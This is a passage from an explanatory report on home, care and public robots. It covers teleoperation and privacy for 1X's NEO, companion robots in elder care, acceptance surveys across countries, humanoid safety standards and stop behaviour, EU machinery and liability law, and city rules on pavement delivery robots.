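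No company has published the share of a home robot's work that operators do. Without that figure, a buyer can't tell whether a robot needs help once a month or every evening.

Because owners book sessions in advance, 1X can spread the work out, which should prevent the kind of queue that stranded Waymo's cars. But booking doesn't help in an emergency. If NEO drops a jar at eleven at night, the operator can't connect until the owner allows it. Faster help would require letting 1X connect more freely, which many owners won't want.

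### Privacy at home

1X tells early buyers fairly plainly that they must accept an employee seeing them and their homes, according to the Russian magazine Computerra (2026). The company promises to blur people in the employee's view and lets owners mark rooms as off limits.

Both protections have drawbacks. SMARTmania notes that blurring a face doesn't hide the letters on the table, and that a robot barred from the bathroom can't clean it. The coloured lights that show when an operator is connected help only people who know what they mean. A visiting plumber or a child's friend won't know, and neither has agreed to be seen by an operator.

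Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025), in *Is it always watching?*, interviewed 19 Americans in March and April 2024 about robots of this general kind. All of them owned a smart home device and had used an AI chatbot. The researchers combined the features of five robots on sale at Amazon into one imaginary product and told participants it was real. They asked about seven situations, such as buying the robot for a child, an elderly relative or therapy. They avoided the words "privacy" and "security" until the last part of the interview, so that people would raise such worries only if they had them.

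Participants' worries depended on the robot's job. They mostly feared that a teaching robot would give false information, while they feared that a medical one would be unreliable. They also worried about what a company could work out by combining the data. For a child's robot, they wanted complete control over the data and preferred the robot to ask permission each time it used any. They expected the American health privacy law, HIPAA, to cover a medical robot, but it currently doesn't.

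Nineteen interviews can show what kinds of worry exist, but not how common they are. Most participants were highly educated and between 35 and 54, and they had to guess what children and elderly people would think. The imaginary robot could see, talk and move around, but its listed features didn't include a stranger controlling its arms. People might object to that more strongly than to anything in the study, or they might find a named employee controlling the robot at an agreed time less creepy than a device that is always listening.

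### Companion robots

Companion robots share the robot vacuum's main advantage, which is that their failures do little harm. Paro, a robotic seal, only has to respond to touch and sound. The best test of it was an Australian trial of 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes, which Wendy Moyle and colleagues published in 2017. For ten weeks, one group spent 15 minutes with Paro three times a week, another spent the same time with a Paro whose electronics were off, and a third received only their usual care.

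Paro, a robotic seal, improved mood and reduced agitation more than usual care did. Its only advantage over the same seal switched off was that people looked at it and talked to it more. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having something soft to hold, and a care home with little money could reasonably try a cuddly toy first.

A 2025 *Geriatric Nursing* review of 41 studies also reported benefits for depression and quality of life, along with concerns about usability and safety, according to Market Business News. But it covered emotional support, physical help and health management together, and improved mood from a robotic seal doesn't show that a humanoid can safely help someone out of bed.

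Some people stay attached to a robot after the novelty has gone. Gray (2026), in *Living with Robots, Life with Robots*, interviewed an elderly man in Tokyo who had lived for four years with a LOVOT, a small wheeled robot designed purely for affection. He had worried at first that he would not be able to keep loving it. He now says he could not imagine life without it, though he also says that a computer created its heart. He is not a typical owner, because he is an ambassador for a scheme that puts stickers on shops where robots are welcome. Gray also mentions people who have looked after an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, for over twenty years, and the scheme's founder, who has lived since 2014 with a Pepper, a model that many shops stopped using.

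These relationships depend on the manufacturer staying in business. In December 2024 the American company behind Moxie, an $800 robot for children, announced it was closing, and parents had to explain to their children why the robot might soon stop talking. NEO makes its basic decisions on a chip in its own body, but it would lose its operators if its manufacturer closed.

### Why care homes put robots back in the cupboard

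The anthropologist James Wright watched a Japanese care home try three robots and described the trial in *Inside Japan's long experiment in automating elder care* (2023). Staff stopped using Hug, a machine for lifting people, after a few days. Wheeling it from room to room took too long, and only a few residents could use it comfortably.

Pepper was supposed to lead the afternoon exercises, but staff found that residents joined in only if a care worker stood beside the robot, copying its movements and repeating what it said. It had a small set of routines, and people were bored after a few weeks. Paro was more popular, but staff had to watch one resident who kept trying to take off its fur and another who refused to eat or go to bed without it.

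In each case the robot did part of a job but also created work, because someone had to fetch it, start it, explain it, clean it and put it away. Wright also cites a national survey of more than 9,000 care institutions, in which only about 10% had introduced any care robot by 2019, after years of government spending.

One home can't represent all of Japan, and broader data seem more favorable to the robots. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka studied Japanese nursing homes. They used differences in local subsidies to separate the effect of the robots from that of good management, since well-run homes might be more likely to buy robots. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less trouble keeping staff.

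The two findings are compatible because "care robot" covers very different devices. The larger study included monitoring equipment, which can alert a night worker when somebody is getting out of bed. Staff don't have to move this equipment around or persuade residents to like it. It can make a hard job more bearable, although care workers still do the lifting.

### Lifting, washing and dressing

According to Brooks, no robot can yet do any of these jobs reliably. The closest project is probably AIREC, a care humanoid from Waseda University. In a demonstration Reuters watched in February 2025, it rolled a man onto his side, as carers do to change an adult's nappy. The man was not a frail patient, and one successful demonstration does not show that the robot could repeat the movement thousands of times without incident. AIREC's lead researcher hoped that care facilities could use it from around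 2030, for at least 10 million yen (about $67,000).

AIREC weighs about 150 kg, which helps it stay balanced while lifting a person. NEO's low weight makes it safer around children but a poor choice for lifting people, even though SlashGear gives its lifting limit as 154 pounds (70 kg), more than many elderly people weigh. If a 30 kg robot like NEO holds a 60 kg person 30 centimetres in front of it, their combined centre of mass is 20 centimetres in front of the robot's own (60 × 0.3 / 90). That is around or beyond its toes, so it would have to lean back a long way to stay upright. For a 150 kg robot, the shift is under 9 centimetres.

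A delivery robot can usually stop when it is unsure, but a care robot lifting someone from a bed to a wheelchair can't simply stop halfway. It has to hold on, put the person down safely or wait for help, and all three take strength and judgement. A remote operator is a poor backup because the connection could fail at the same moment.

Washing a person involves water, soap and thin skin that tears easily. Dressing means guiding a stiff arm into a sleeve without forcing it, and the person may pull away because of pain, confusion or embarrassment. The beds and towels that Figure's robots handled don't pull away, so success at housework shouldn't lead anyone to predict robotic bodily care much sooner.

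### What would count as independent use

A robot is in independent use when ordinary buyers rely on it for months and no operator is available. A company could test this by switching off remote operation for 30 days in a few hundred customers' homes. It would then publish how many chores people asked for, how many the robot finished, how often a resident stepped in, and what the robot broke. The homes should include stairs, pets and children, and should not belong to employees.

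A fall in operator hours would also be a good sign, but only if the list of chores stayed the same. Blocking difficult jobs, as 1X is doing with cooking, is sensible for safety and can reduce those hours, but it doesn't make the robots more autonomous.

Subscriptions will provide evidence that is harder to exaggerate. Someone who has paid $20,000 for a disappointing robot may keep it out of stubbornness, while someone paying $499 a month can cancel. If most subscribers are still paying after a year and hardly use the operators, the robot is probably useful enough to justify the fee.

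Even a month without a serious injury in 300 homes would not establish that a robot is safe. That is 9,000 robot-days, so the true rate could still be as high as one serious injury every 3,000 robot-days, or about one every eight years in each household. A month without a serious injury in 10,000 homes would lower that limit to about one every 270 years.

The key figure for care homes is staff minutes per resident, including the time spent fetching, cleaning and watching the robot. It would also help to visit a year after the researchers have left and the subsidy has ended, to see whether the robot is still in use.

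## What people say they would accept

Most people who answer surveys about robots are guessing at what they would accept. They may own a robot vacuum cleaner, but few have shared a kitchen or a care home with a robot that has arms. Their answers still matter for timelines, because a robot that works will spread slowly if people don't want it near them.

### Home-care robots in Japan

In September 2025 a team led by Sayuri Suwa, a professor of nursing at Chiba University, published a survey of older people, their families, care workers and robot developers in Japan. The university says 4,890 people took part but reports results from only 1,122 actual or potential users and 83 developers. If 4,890 is the number of people the researchers approached, about a quarter gave usable answers, and people interested in robots were probably more likely to reply.

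Researchers asked people whether they would like to use a home-care robot when receiving care, and when caring for a relative. In both cases, people under 65, who might buy a robot for a parent, were more willing than older people, who are the most likely to need one soon. Women were slightly more willing than men. Willingness was also higher among people who followed news about robots or wanted to try new ones.

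People were open to the robots only if they saw them as good for society, and those in favour wanted privacy protections and a say in how the robots are developed. About 80% of users would share data such as vital signs and voice recordings with health professionals for research, but only 40–50% would share them with robotics companies. This reluctance is awkward for a company like 1X, which plans to improve its robots with recordings from customers' homes.

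University College Dublin's *Most willing to accept caregiving robots as solution to long-term care challenge* announced the same study, but "most" is hard to check because Chiba's announcement gives no overall percentage. *A comparative study to elucidate factors explaining willingness to use home-care robots*, which covers Japan, Ireland and Finland, used a questionnaire that defined "home-care robot" broadly, as devices and systems that do things like monitor older people or support them and their carers. A bedside sensor would qualify, and someone willing to use one may not be willing to let a 150 kg humanoid roll her onto her side.

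### The robot, the place and the wording

Germans are evenly split on having a humanoid robot at home. Bitkom's *Smart Home 2026* (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,159 people by telephone in June and July 2026. Asked whether they could in principle imagine using a humanoid robot in their household, 48% said yes and 47% said no, but more people gave a firm no (27%) than a firm yes (18%). More than half worried about giving up control in their own home, and 46% would find a human-like robot there uncanny.

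The 48% of Germans who could imagine having a robot mostly wanted it for chores. Among them, 87% would let it tidy up and 55% would let it help somebody who needs care. The 55% make up only about a quarter of all Germans (0.55 × 0.48 ≈ 26%).

GFU and Oliver Wyman's *Hier sind die Roboter* (2025), an online survey from May 2025, asked about 1,300 Germans whether they could imagine a robot supporting them in the next five to ten years. It left out the word "humanoid". Respondents were just as divided, with 36% at the negative end of the scale and 37% at the positive end.

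American figures vary more. YouGov's *Two in five Americans are interested in having a household robot* found 38% interested after an electronics show in January 2025, with 52% among adults under 35 and 26% among those aged 55 and over. Ten months later, Altman Solon's *Humanoid Home Robots* (2025), a consultancy's survey of over 1,000 consumers, found 65% interested. Opinion is unlikely to have shifted that much so quickly, and differences in wording and sampling probably account for much of the gap.

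Care is less popular than cleaning in the United States too. YouGov found 93% support for having a robot clean floors and 55% for having one look after elderly people or children. These percentages must be of people already interested in a robot, since only 38% of adults were. In South Korea, *Preferences and Expectations for Home Robot Tasks* found that people would rather have a robot remind them to take medicine than prescribe it. A third gave saving time as their reason for wanting a home robot, while 8% chose its social features.

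The wording of the question matters most when people are asked about care. TechRadar's *Ask people if they want to be cared for by a robot* relays an observation that most people say no to that question, but yes when asked if they want a robot that would keep them in their own home for longer. *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* describes the same pattern in earlier surveys. Both answers can be sincere, because the second question mentions a benefit and people answering it compare the robot with a nursing home rather than a kind human carer.

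In public places, people seem to prefer robots they don't have to deal with. Semafor reports a 2026 American survey in which most people were comfortable with robots in a grocery store's stock room or loading dock, but only 39% were comfortable with them at the self-checkout. In a British survey by the technology company Hexagon, reported by TechRadar, over half thought robots belonged in factories and warehouses, compared with 34% for hospitals and clinics. More people preferred machine-like robots (27%) than human-like ones (14%), which should worry companies building humanoids for homes.

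Futurism's *Poll Shows Americans Shun Physical Robots But Welcome Smart Home Assistants* reports that 61% of the 2,021 American internet users Brookings polled in 2018 were uncomfortable with robots in their homes and 16% were comfortable. In the Altman Solon survey seven years later, about half were comfortable with humanoids, according to Consulting.us' *Consumers interested in home robots, but not willing to pay up yet*. Attitudes may well have warmed, but the polls used different questions and samples, so the 34-point difference in the share who were comfortable doesn't measure by how much.

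Pew Research Center (2026) asked a better-designed question about driverless cars. In February 2026, it asked 5,119 American adults how comfortable they would be riding in one. It offered five levels of comfort and reversed their order for some people so that no answer benefited from being listed first. Only 23% were at least somewhat comfortable, while 71% were not too comfortable or not at all comfortable. If Pew asks the same question again in 2028, a difference in the results would be evidence that attitudes had changed.

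### Is Japan uniquely welcoming?

Some research supports the claim that Japanese people are unusually fond of robots. *Public vs Media Opinion on Robots* (Javaheri, Moghadamnejad and colleagues, 2019) cites one study in which people in Western countries feared that robots would threaten what makes humans special, while Japanese people did not, and another in which people in Korea and Japan were more open than people in Spain to buying a robot tutor.

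A newer comparison instead found higher average acceptance in Germany than in Japan. Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, showed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan a picture of a cleaning robot about a metre tall and described an encounter with it. They asked, "Would you accept autonomous cleaning robots in your city?" On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"), the Germans averaged 5.74 and the Japanese 5.44. The Japanese participants also reported more fear and a stronger sense of threat.

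The difference in acceptance is too small and uncertain to show that Germans are especially fond of robots. If you picked one person from each country at random, the German would be the more accepting about 56% of the time. The difference is also only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the researchers compared the countries on 21 measures, which would produce about one such result by chance even if the countries were identical.

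Another possible explanation is that Japanese participants avoided the ends of the scale. Twelve of the measures that differed significantly were attitudes or feelings, and on eleven of them the Japanese average was closer to the middle. For example, Japanese participants gave less positive answers than Germans and denied being afraid less strongly. Zeng and colleagues treat the differences as real, and some may be, but a study of what people do around the robot would be a better test.

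*Developing a model to explain users' ethical perceptions* (2024) surveyed 528 people in Japan, 296 in Ireland and 180 in Finland about care robots, and a single model explained ethical attitudes reasonably well in all three countries. This suggests that people in Japan consider much the same things as people elsewhere, though it doesn't show which country is keenest on care robots.

Gray discusses scholars who attribute Japan's image as a robot-loving nation partly to promotion by its government and companies. She also found that people who treat a robot as family hesitate to take it to a café because they don't know whether other customers will complain. Some shops display stickers telling these owners that they may bring their robots in, which wouldn't be necessary if everyone welcomed robots. Some Japanese communities clearly have an unusual affection for companion robots, but we can't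 assume that commuters or care-home residents share it.

### People who have met a robot

*From Framework to Reliable Practice* (Oruma, Colomo-Palacios and Gkioulos, 2025) describes a robot receptionist at a Norwegian university college and reports answers from 35 staff and students who had volunteered to use it. The robot presented courses and campus life in English and Norwegian through speech, slides and videos. Almost two-thirds of the volunteers had never interacted with a social robot before.

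Of the 35 participants, 80% rated the robot's physical safety positively. With so few people, the true figure for similar volunteers could be from about 64% to 90%. Accessibility scored lowest, at 60.6%. Participants pointed out the screen was at an awkward height for wheelchair users and the robot had no speech input or sign language. Some also wanted a larger on-screen keyboard and a more natural voice.

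The high scores for things users can't see deserve less weight. About 85% were positive about cybersecurity and 90% about compliance with European privacy law, though nobody can judge either by using a robot's screen. These scores measure trust in the college and its researchers, who had covered the robot's cameras and explained the study to everyone beforehand.

In Japan, visitors to an event called Avatar Land met robots doing physical tasks without human supervision. *Public Evaluation on Potential Social Impacts of Fully Autonomous Cybernetic Avatars* (2025) reports that the 333 participants were interested in having such robots in daily life, and that their main doubt was whether the robots could reliably finish a task. Cost and human-like interaction worried them less. People who go to a robot event are more enthusiastic than average, so their doubts are more informative than their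 interest. The BEHAVIOR results also give reason to doubt that robots can reliably finish tasks.

Meeting a real robot may make people more favourable towards robots. *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* cites a review of robots in various workplaces, in which studies that used real robots found positive attitudes more often than studies that only described them. Zeng and colleagues also found that people with more experience of robots were more accepting of them in both countries, apparently because experience affected other attitudes such as trust. Their statistical method infers the direction of cause and effect from a single survey, but it can be wrong if something outside the survey, such as living in a big city, affects both experience and acceptance. Acceptance could also lead to experience, since people who like robots seek them out.

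Participants in the Norwegian, Avatar Land and German–Japanese studies answered questions about robots only once, so their answers can't show whether exposure changes minds. Researchers would have to question the same people before a robot arrives and again months later. In Japan, care-home residents were bored with Pepper after a few weeks, while the LOVOT owner grew more attached over four years. Exposure to a robot probably makes people more accepting of it if it does something they want, and less accepting if it doesn't.

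### From saying yes to living with one

It is easy to tell an interviewer that you could imagine having a robot, because the question usually leaves out the price and lets you assume the robot works. According to Consulting.us, the Americans in the Altman Solon survey were interested in home robots but unwilling to pay what they cost. A better question would describe a robot that costs $20,000, takes two minutes to fold a jumper and sometimes needs a stranger to steer it.

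People can also be more reluctant in surveys than in practice. Bitkom found that 33% of Germans use a robot vacuum cleaner, up seven percentage points in two years. Many of them probably bought one without deciding whether they approve of robots, because the word brings to mind something with a face. If a useful home robot arrives, its owners may soon think of it as an appliance, and today's 47% refusal rate would be a poor guide to sales.

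The people who like the idea of a care robot may not be the ones who would have to run it. In *UNRAQ*, a survey about social robots for older people, 83% of caregivers and 90% of other respondents thought such a robot would be useful. But only 35% of respondents aged 60 and over, and 22% of younger ones, thought older people would manage with it. If older people can't manage it, a caregiver will have to help, as happened in the care home that Wright studied.

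A person who buys a robot can't accept it on behalf of everyone else who will be near it. Suppose two adults share a home and each has a 48% chance of being open to a humanoid. If their views were independent, both would be open to it in 23% of such homes. Couples tend to think alike, so the real share is probably higher, but it can't exceed 48%. Children, visitors and cleaners also have views, which the survey question doesn't cover.

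A customer who orders a meal by delivery robot benefits from it, while the people it passes on the street get only the inconvenience. Zeng and colleagues use the term "existence acceptance" for a bystander's passive approval of a robot's presence in a shared space. This is the right thing to ask about, but even a high average doesn't amount to consent. If a robot passes 1,000 people a day and 95% of them accept it, 50 people a day do not.

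### What 90% comfort would mean

Before officials could test the 90% target that Japan's Cabinet Office set for 2030, they would have to specify the robot, task and place that its "certain conditions" cover, such as a delivery robot in a hospital corridor. They would also have to rule out remote operators, since people may feel differently about a robot if they know somebody is steering it.

A survey of people near a robot misses everyone the robot has driven away. Suppose 1,000 people normally use a station entrance, and 100 of them switch to another one when a robot arrives. If 92% of the remaining 900 say they are comfortable, the result meets a 90% threshold, but those people make up only 83% of the original 1,000. Researchers should therefore choose whom to survey before the robot arrives. They should also report results separately for children, frail people and wheelchair users, because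 90% of people overall could be comfortable with a robot that upsets nearly everyone in a small group.

The question should offer several levels of comfort, as Pew's does, and officials should decide in advance whether "somewhat comfortable" counts. Asking again after a week and after six months would show whether people's answers change. Researchers could also record how often people step back, change direction or ask staff to remove the robot, which would catch some discomfort that people are too polite to mention.

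The sample also has to be large enough. In a random sample of 333 people, the number who tried the autonomous robots at Avatar Land, about 310 (93%) would have to be comfortable to give 95% confidence that the true share was above 90%.

No present figure measures quite this. The closest ones fall short, mostly by a long way.

| Robot and setting | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
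| Cleaning robot in the city | 169 people in Japan (Zeng and colleagues) | Above the middle of the acceptance scale | Roughly three-quarters |
| University receptionist | 35 volunteers in Norway (Oruma and colleagues) | Positive about physical safety | 80% |
| Humanoids | Over 1,000 US consumers (Altman Solon) | Comfortable | About half |
| Humanoid at home | 1,159 people in Germany (Bitkom) | Could imagine using one | 48% |
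| Robots at a grocery self-checkout | US adults (Semafor) | Comfortable | 39% |
| Riding in a driverless car | 5,119 US adults (Pew Research Center) | At least somewhat comfortable | 23% |

The three-quarters figure is a rough estimate from the published average and spread, assuming the answers follow a bell curve. It is the most relevant figure because it comes from Japan and concerns bystanders, but respondents were looking at a picture of a slow floor-cleaning robot. Japan could plausibly get from there to 90% by 2030 if "certain conditions" means a robot like that in a quiet corridor. The target looks out of reach by then for a humanoid that helps people wash, partly because hardly anyone will have tried one.

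## Safety standards and rules for robots among the public

A care home that wants a walking robot has to satisfy its residents and its insurer. The insurer will want to know how likely the robot is to hurt someone and whether that risk is acceptable. For most machines, insurers can rely on a safety standard for both answers. To write one, manufacturers, safety engineers and other experts agree on an acceptable level of risk and on the design rules and tests that show a machine meets it.

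Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are voluntary, but buyers write them into contracts, insurers ask about them, and regulators borrow from them. For example, American workplace-safety guidance on robots draws on ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots. The lack of a standard therefore rarely makes a robot illegal, but it slows sales because the manufacturer has to persuade each buyer and insurer separately. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report for a study group of the engineering body IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) write that the manufacturer of a balancing robot now bears the whole burden of proving it safe.

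### The stop-button problem

A factory robot arm has a red emergency button that cuts the power and applies the brakes, and the arm stays in place because it is bolted to the floor. A walking robot needs power to stay upright, so pressing the same button could make it fall on the person who pressed it. Tech Briefs reports that Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told an industry meeting that humanoids don't even have "that easy big red button".

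A robot that locks its joints in mid-step still falls over. The average humanoid in Prather and Keller's survey is 1.63 m tall and weighs 66 kg. Modeled as a rigid pole that starts with a five-degree lean, it would take about 1.2 seconds to reach the floor. That might be enough time for an alert adult to move away, but not for someone using a walking frame.

Prather and Keller give an example of how a standard could grade what robots do after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power.

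| Level | What the robot does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts all power at once | Collapses wherever it is |
| 1 | Applies brakes | Can topple with its joints locked |
| 2 | Curls up to make itself smaller | Ignores who is nearby |
| 3 | Looks around, then moves to a safe position | Needs working sensors and software |
| 4 | Always moves so that a collapse would miss people | Needs a clear direction to fall in |

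A variant of level 3 also keeps enough power in the joints to finish the movement if the main supply fails.

Level 3 sounds best for a home, but it relies on software to make the robot safe, and people often press a stop button because the software has gone wrong. The manufacturer would need a separate controller, with its own sensors and battery, that still works when the main one fails. Curling up is cruder but needs less judgement, so it may be the better choice when the robot's cameras are faulty.

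Level 4 works in a warehouse aisle with one person in it, but it may not work in a crowded station, where there may be people in every direction the robot could fall.

Another solution is to keep people out of the area where a falling robot could hit them. Prather and Keller describe a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, extended in the direction the robot is moving. When someone enters, the robot keeps both feet on the ground and stands nearly still. For the average humanoid, the zone covers about 8.3 square metres, which is most of a small kitchen. A robot that stopped whenever someone entered the zone would rarely finish the washing-up while a family was at home. A person would also have to enter the zone to reach a button on the robot's back.

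A robot on a wide, heavy wheeled base avoids most of this, because it stays upright with the power off. This is a strong reason to expect care homes to use wheeled robots before walking ones.

### Why the usual safety arithmetic doesn't fit

Engineers usually rate a safety system by how often its parts fail dangerously. For the most critical functions of industrial robots, ISO 10218 typically requires a level that corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

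A humanoid can fall over even when nothing has broken. Suppose its safety circuits fail once every million hours, but it slips on a wet floor and falls once every thousand hours. The circuits would meet the requirement, but slipping would cause 99.9% of the falls.

Prather and Keller therefore recommend borrowing from the standards for automated cars, which also cover whether the car's intended behaviour is safe when every part works. They propose tests in which engineers push the robot, load it unevenly or make it walk over rough ground, and record when it falls. But they concede that no one can write tests for every combination of task, floor and disturbance. Nobody has shown that a robot that does well in such tests will also do well at work.

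### Two ISO standards, one for factories and one for service

The committee draft of ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. When the work was proposed, BSI, the British standards body, explained that existing industrial standards left these robots out. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of their moving around, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots.

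ISO 25785-1 won't cover everyday human spaces, because it applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out household robots and robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A humanoid that a remote worker steers all the time would therefore be outside its scope even in a factory.

In June 2026 the committee was still reviewing its draft. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, published by Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, says that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That would put publication in mid-2028. A second part, on using these robots in particular applications, will follow separately.

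ISO 13482 is the main standard for robots outside industry. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, which it divides into mobile servants, physical assistants such as exoskeletons, and machines that carry people. It requires designers to minimise the risk of the robot overturning or falling, but refers to wheelchair tests for stability. Prather and Keller point out that these tests don't cover a machine that balances itself and takes steps.

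They also say the standard is a poor fit for public places. For outdoor delivery, they want it expanded, along with new standards for rough ground and for dealing with roads. Most people who meet a pavement robot can't be expected to know that it has a manual, unlike the user of a personal care robot, who can read one.

The revision addresses some of this. It extends the scope from personal care robots to service robots, including commercial ones. The 2024 draft of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* has sections on collisions, autonomous decisions, mental stress, lifts and how people become aware of a robot. But the European version, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), has no requirements for robots in road traffic, so a delivery robot that complies with it on the pavement would need other rules to cross the street.

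Voting on that draft closed in November 2024. A European catalogue gave 22 March 2026 as the publication date, but in June 2026 ISO still listed the revision as a final draft awaiting approval. Standards committees can miss their dates, so mid-2028 is better read as the earliest likely date for ISO 25785-1.

### What European law will require

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It is legally binding, whereas ISO standards are voluntary. Autonomous mobile machines must either work in an enclosed, protected zone or have devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a risk. They need both if the risk assessment requires it. Shops can't enclose their floors during opening hours, so robots there will depend on detection devices.

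Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function that lets a remote supervisor watch it and receive warnings. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and only when they can see its movements and working area. The control system must perform the safety functions itself, even when the supervisor is giving orders.

These rules don't fit remote assistance well. On a strict reading, a supervisor may only stop the robot, start it or move it to safety, so the remote worker in the lobby example isn't allowed to tell the robot that a patch of glare is ordinary floor. The regulation has separate rules for drivers, including people who guide a machine by remote control, but this worker isn't driving the robot either.

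The machine must also be unable to operate when its supervisory function is inactive. If a lost connection counts as inactive, a network failure would stop every robot in a building at once.

Remote-controlled machines have to stop automatically if the driver loses control or if a confirming signal doesn't arrive in time. A walking robot would have to stop by standing still with its motors on, since switching them off could make it fall, as a stop button that cuts power can.

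It isn't clear how much of this will apply in homes. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment. A robot vacuum clearly fits that description. A 60 kg humanoid sold to do housework might too, although it poses dangers that a vacuum doesn't.

The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply to robots for up to a year and a half without detailed AI requirements, though its general safety requirements will still apply. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains that a law in force since July 2026 moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them.

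### Who pays when a robot hurts someone

Suppose a humanoid falls on a plumber who is visiting its owner. If a company employee was steering it carelessly, the plumber would probably have a claim against the company. If the robot was acting by itself, the plumber might claim that it was defective. If the owner was steering it from the office, the owner may have to pay. The plumber can't tell by looking at the robot whether someone was steering it, or who, so the outcome may depend on records that only the manufacturer holds.

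A new EU product liability directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and doesn't require an injured person to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must presume a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. This gives manufacturers a financial reason to follow the Machinery Regulation even where inspectors rarely check.

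In the United States, a person injured by a humanoid robot would rely mainly on state law about negligence and defective products. A recognised safety standard would help both sides, because a court could compare the robot with it. Without one, each side would hire experts to argue about how steady a humanoid ought to be. Insurers find that uncertainty hard to price, so they may charge more or refuse cover.

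### Cities that permit, limit or ban pavement robots

American cities decided what to do about delivery robots without waiting for international standards. "Make Room for Robots," by Moe and Andrews (*Issues in Science and Technology*, summer 2026), shows how much their decisions differ.

Los Angeles permits the robots under conditions that include speed limits, weight caps, accessible signs and data sharing with the city. It manages bikes, scooters and street vendors in much the same way, because they compete for the same pavement. Neighboring Glendale limits its pilot to 60 robots.

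In Chicago, local politicians can decide for their own areas. In February 2026 an alderman in one of the 14 pilot neighbourhoods said he would block further expansion there after overwhelming feedback from residents. By mid-April more than 4,300 people had signed the petition to pause the programme, and over a quarter of them had reported incidents, bringing the total to more than 1,000 reports, about three times the figure in early December. The petition had become better known in the meantime, so the robots had not necessarily become three times as dangerous.

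Toronto bans delivery robots from pavements and bike lanes. Its council voted for the ban in December 2021, after the city's accessibility committee warned that the robots were a hazard to people with low vision or limited mobility. Knoxville and Jackson have bans too.

A ban immediately protects wheelchair users from blocked ramps, but it also prevents the city from learning on its own streets whether narrower or slower robots would be acceptable. Los Angeles can find this out, but only if the companies report the number of trips as well as incidents. If the city finds that one in 500 robots blocks a ramp, it can require improvement as a condition of the next permit.

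### Two proposals for governing robots in public

On 25 September 2025, people from government, industry, healthcare, urban planning and standards bodies met in Boston to discuss robots in shared spaces. According to MassRobotics, the robotics centre that hosted the workshop, they took it as settled that robots will appear in public, and agreed that the main risk now is that governance may not develop quickly or coherently enough to earn people's trust.

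They recommended registering robots so people can identify them, setting basic safety requirements, and adapting operating rules to the place, the time and how crowded it is. They also wanted standard incident reports, supported by limited "black box" recordings like those in aircraft. The recordings would help the plumber, because they could show who or what was controlling the robot when it fell.

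One of the workshop's principles is that the robot must adapt to bystanders, not the other way round. A sensible rule might let a robot benefit when people step aside, as the cafeteria robot did, but forbid it from relying on them to do so.

Moe and Andrews propose that officials ask three questions about any robot.

- **What kind of space is it in?** A private room, a mall, a pavement and the air above a street already have different rules.
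- **What interactions does it create?** A patient can consent to a walking aid, but strangers in a crowd can't each consent to a camera on wheels.
- **What infrastructure does it depend on?** A vacuum cleaner that fails affects one household, while robots that share a network can all fail together.

The owner of an office building sets the rules for a parcel robot in the lobby, because the lobby is only conditionally open to the public. The robot meets visitors who haven't agreed to any terms, so it needs rules for giving way and for what its cameras record. It also depends on the lift and the Wi-Fi, so before signing the contract the owner could require a security check and ask who will move the robot if it loses Wi-Fi while blocking a door.

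The questions are most useful for fleets. Moe and Andrews report that Waymo's cars made nearly 1,600 stops during the San Francisco power cut, and that an emergency dispatcher waited on hold for almost an hour. Traffic law regulates cars individually, so they suggest borrowing from the rules that require telephone companies to keep backup power and coordinate repairs after disasters. Cities could also require a minimum number of remote staff.

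Automated heating and lighting came into buildings without much need for new laws, but they are a poor guide to regulating robots in private interiors, because some robots could fall on a child. Existing product law may well be enough for a robot vacuum, but a walking humanoid needs tests that standards committees haven't yet written.

### Is governance the main brake?

The workshop's claim is about trust in public places, but people often make the broader claim that rules now hold robots back more than technology does. The workshop's organisers included the standards body ASTM and the US measurement institute NIST, whose job is to develop standards and tests. They have relevant experience but were also likely to conclude that more standards are needed.

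The broader claim is at least partly right for pavement delivery robots. They already complete most of their trips, and a council vote decides whether they can operate in Toronto. But the council banned them in response to how they behave. A robot that reliably kept off ramps and out of people's way would be easier to legalise.

For housework, robots' limited abilities are clearly a bigger obstacle than regulation. No federal agency has to approve a household robot before it goes on sale in the United States, yet humanoids built for chores are still unreliable, and most have been ordered but not delivered.

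The rules for walking robots are late partly because the engineering is unfinished. A committee can't specify a test for safe falling until engineers have found a way for robots to fall safely near people. Novanta says the committee also wants to avoid overly prescriptive requirements while control systems are changing fast. Detailed requirements set in 2022 might have been wrong for the robots of 2026.

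But a lack of rules can also keep robots from improving. Engineers need experience with robots around people to write good tests, and cautious buyers won't provide that experience without a standard. Prather and Keller therefore recommend continuing to use humanoids around people while the standards develop. Restricted workplaces are the obvious place to do this, since an employer can train everyone who comes near the robots.

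If factory orders for humanoid robots jump within a year of ISO 25785-1's publication, buyers were probably waiting for the standard. Otherwise, the robots probably weren't worth buying yet.

### Approvals and start dates still to come

| Date | What is due | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | EU product liability directive | Injuries from defective products, including software |
| 20 January 2027 | EU Machinery Regulation | Autonomous mobile machines, with exclusions for some household appliances |
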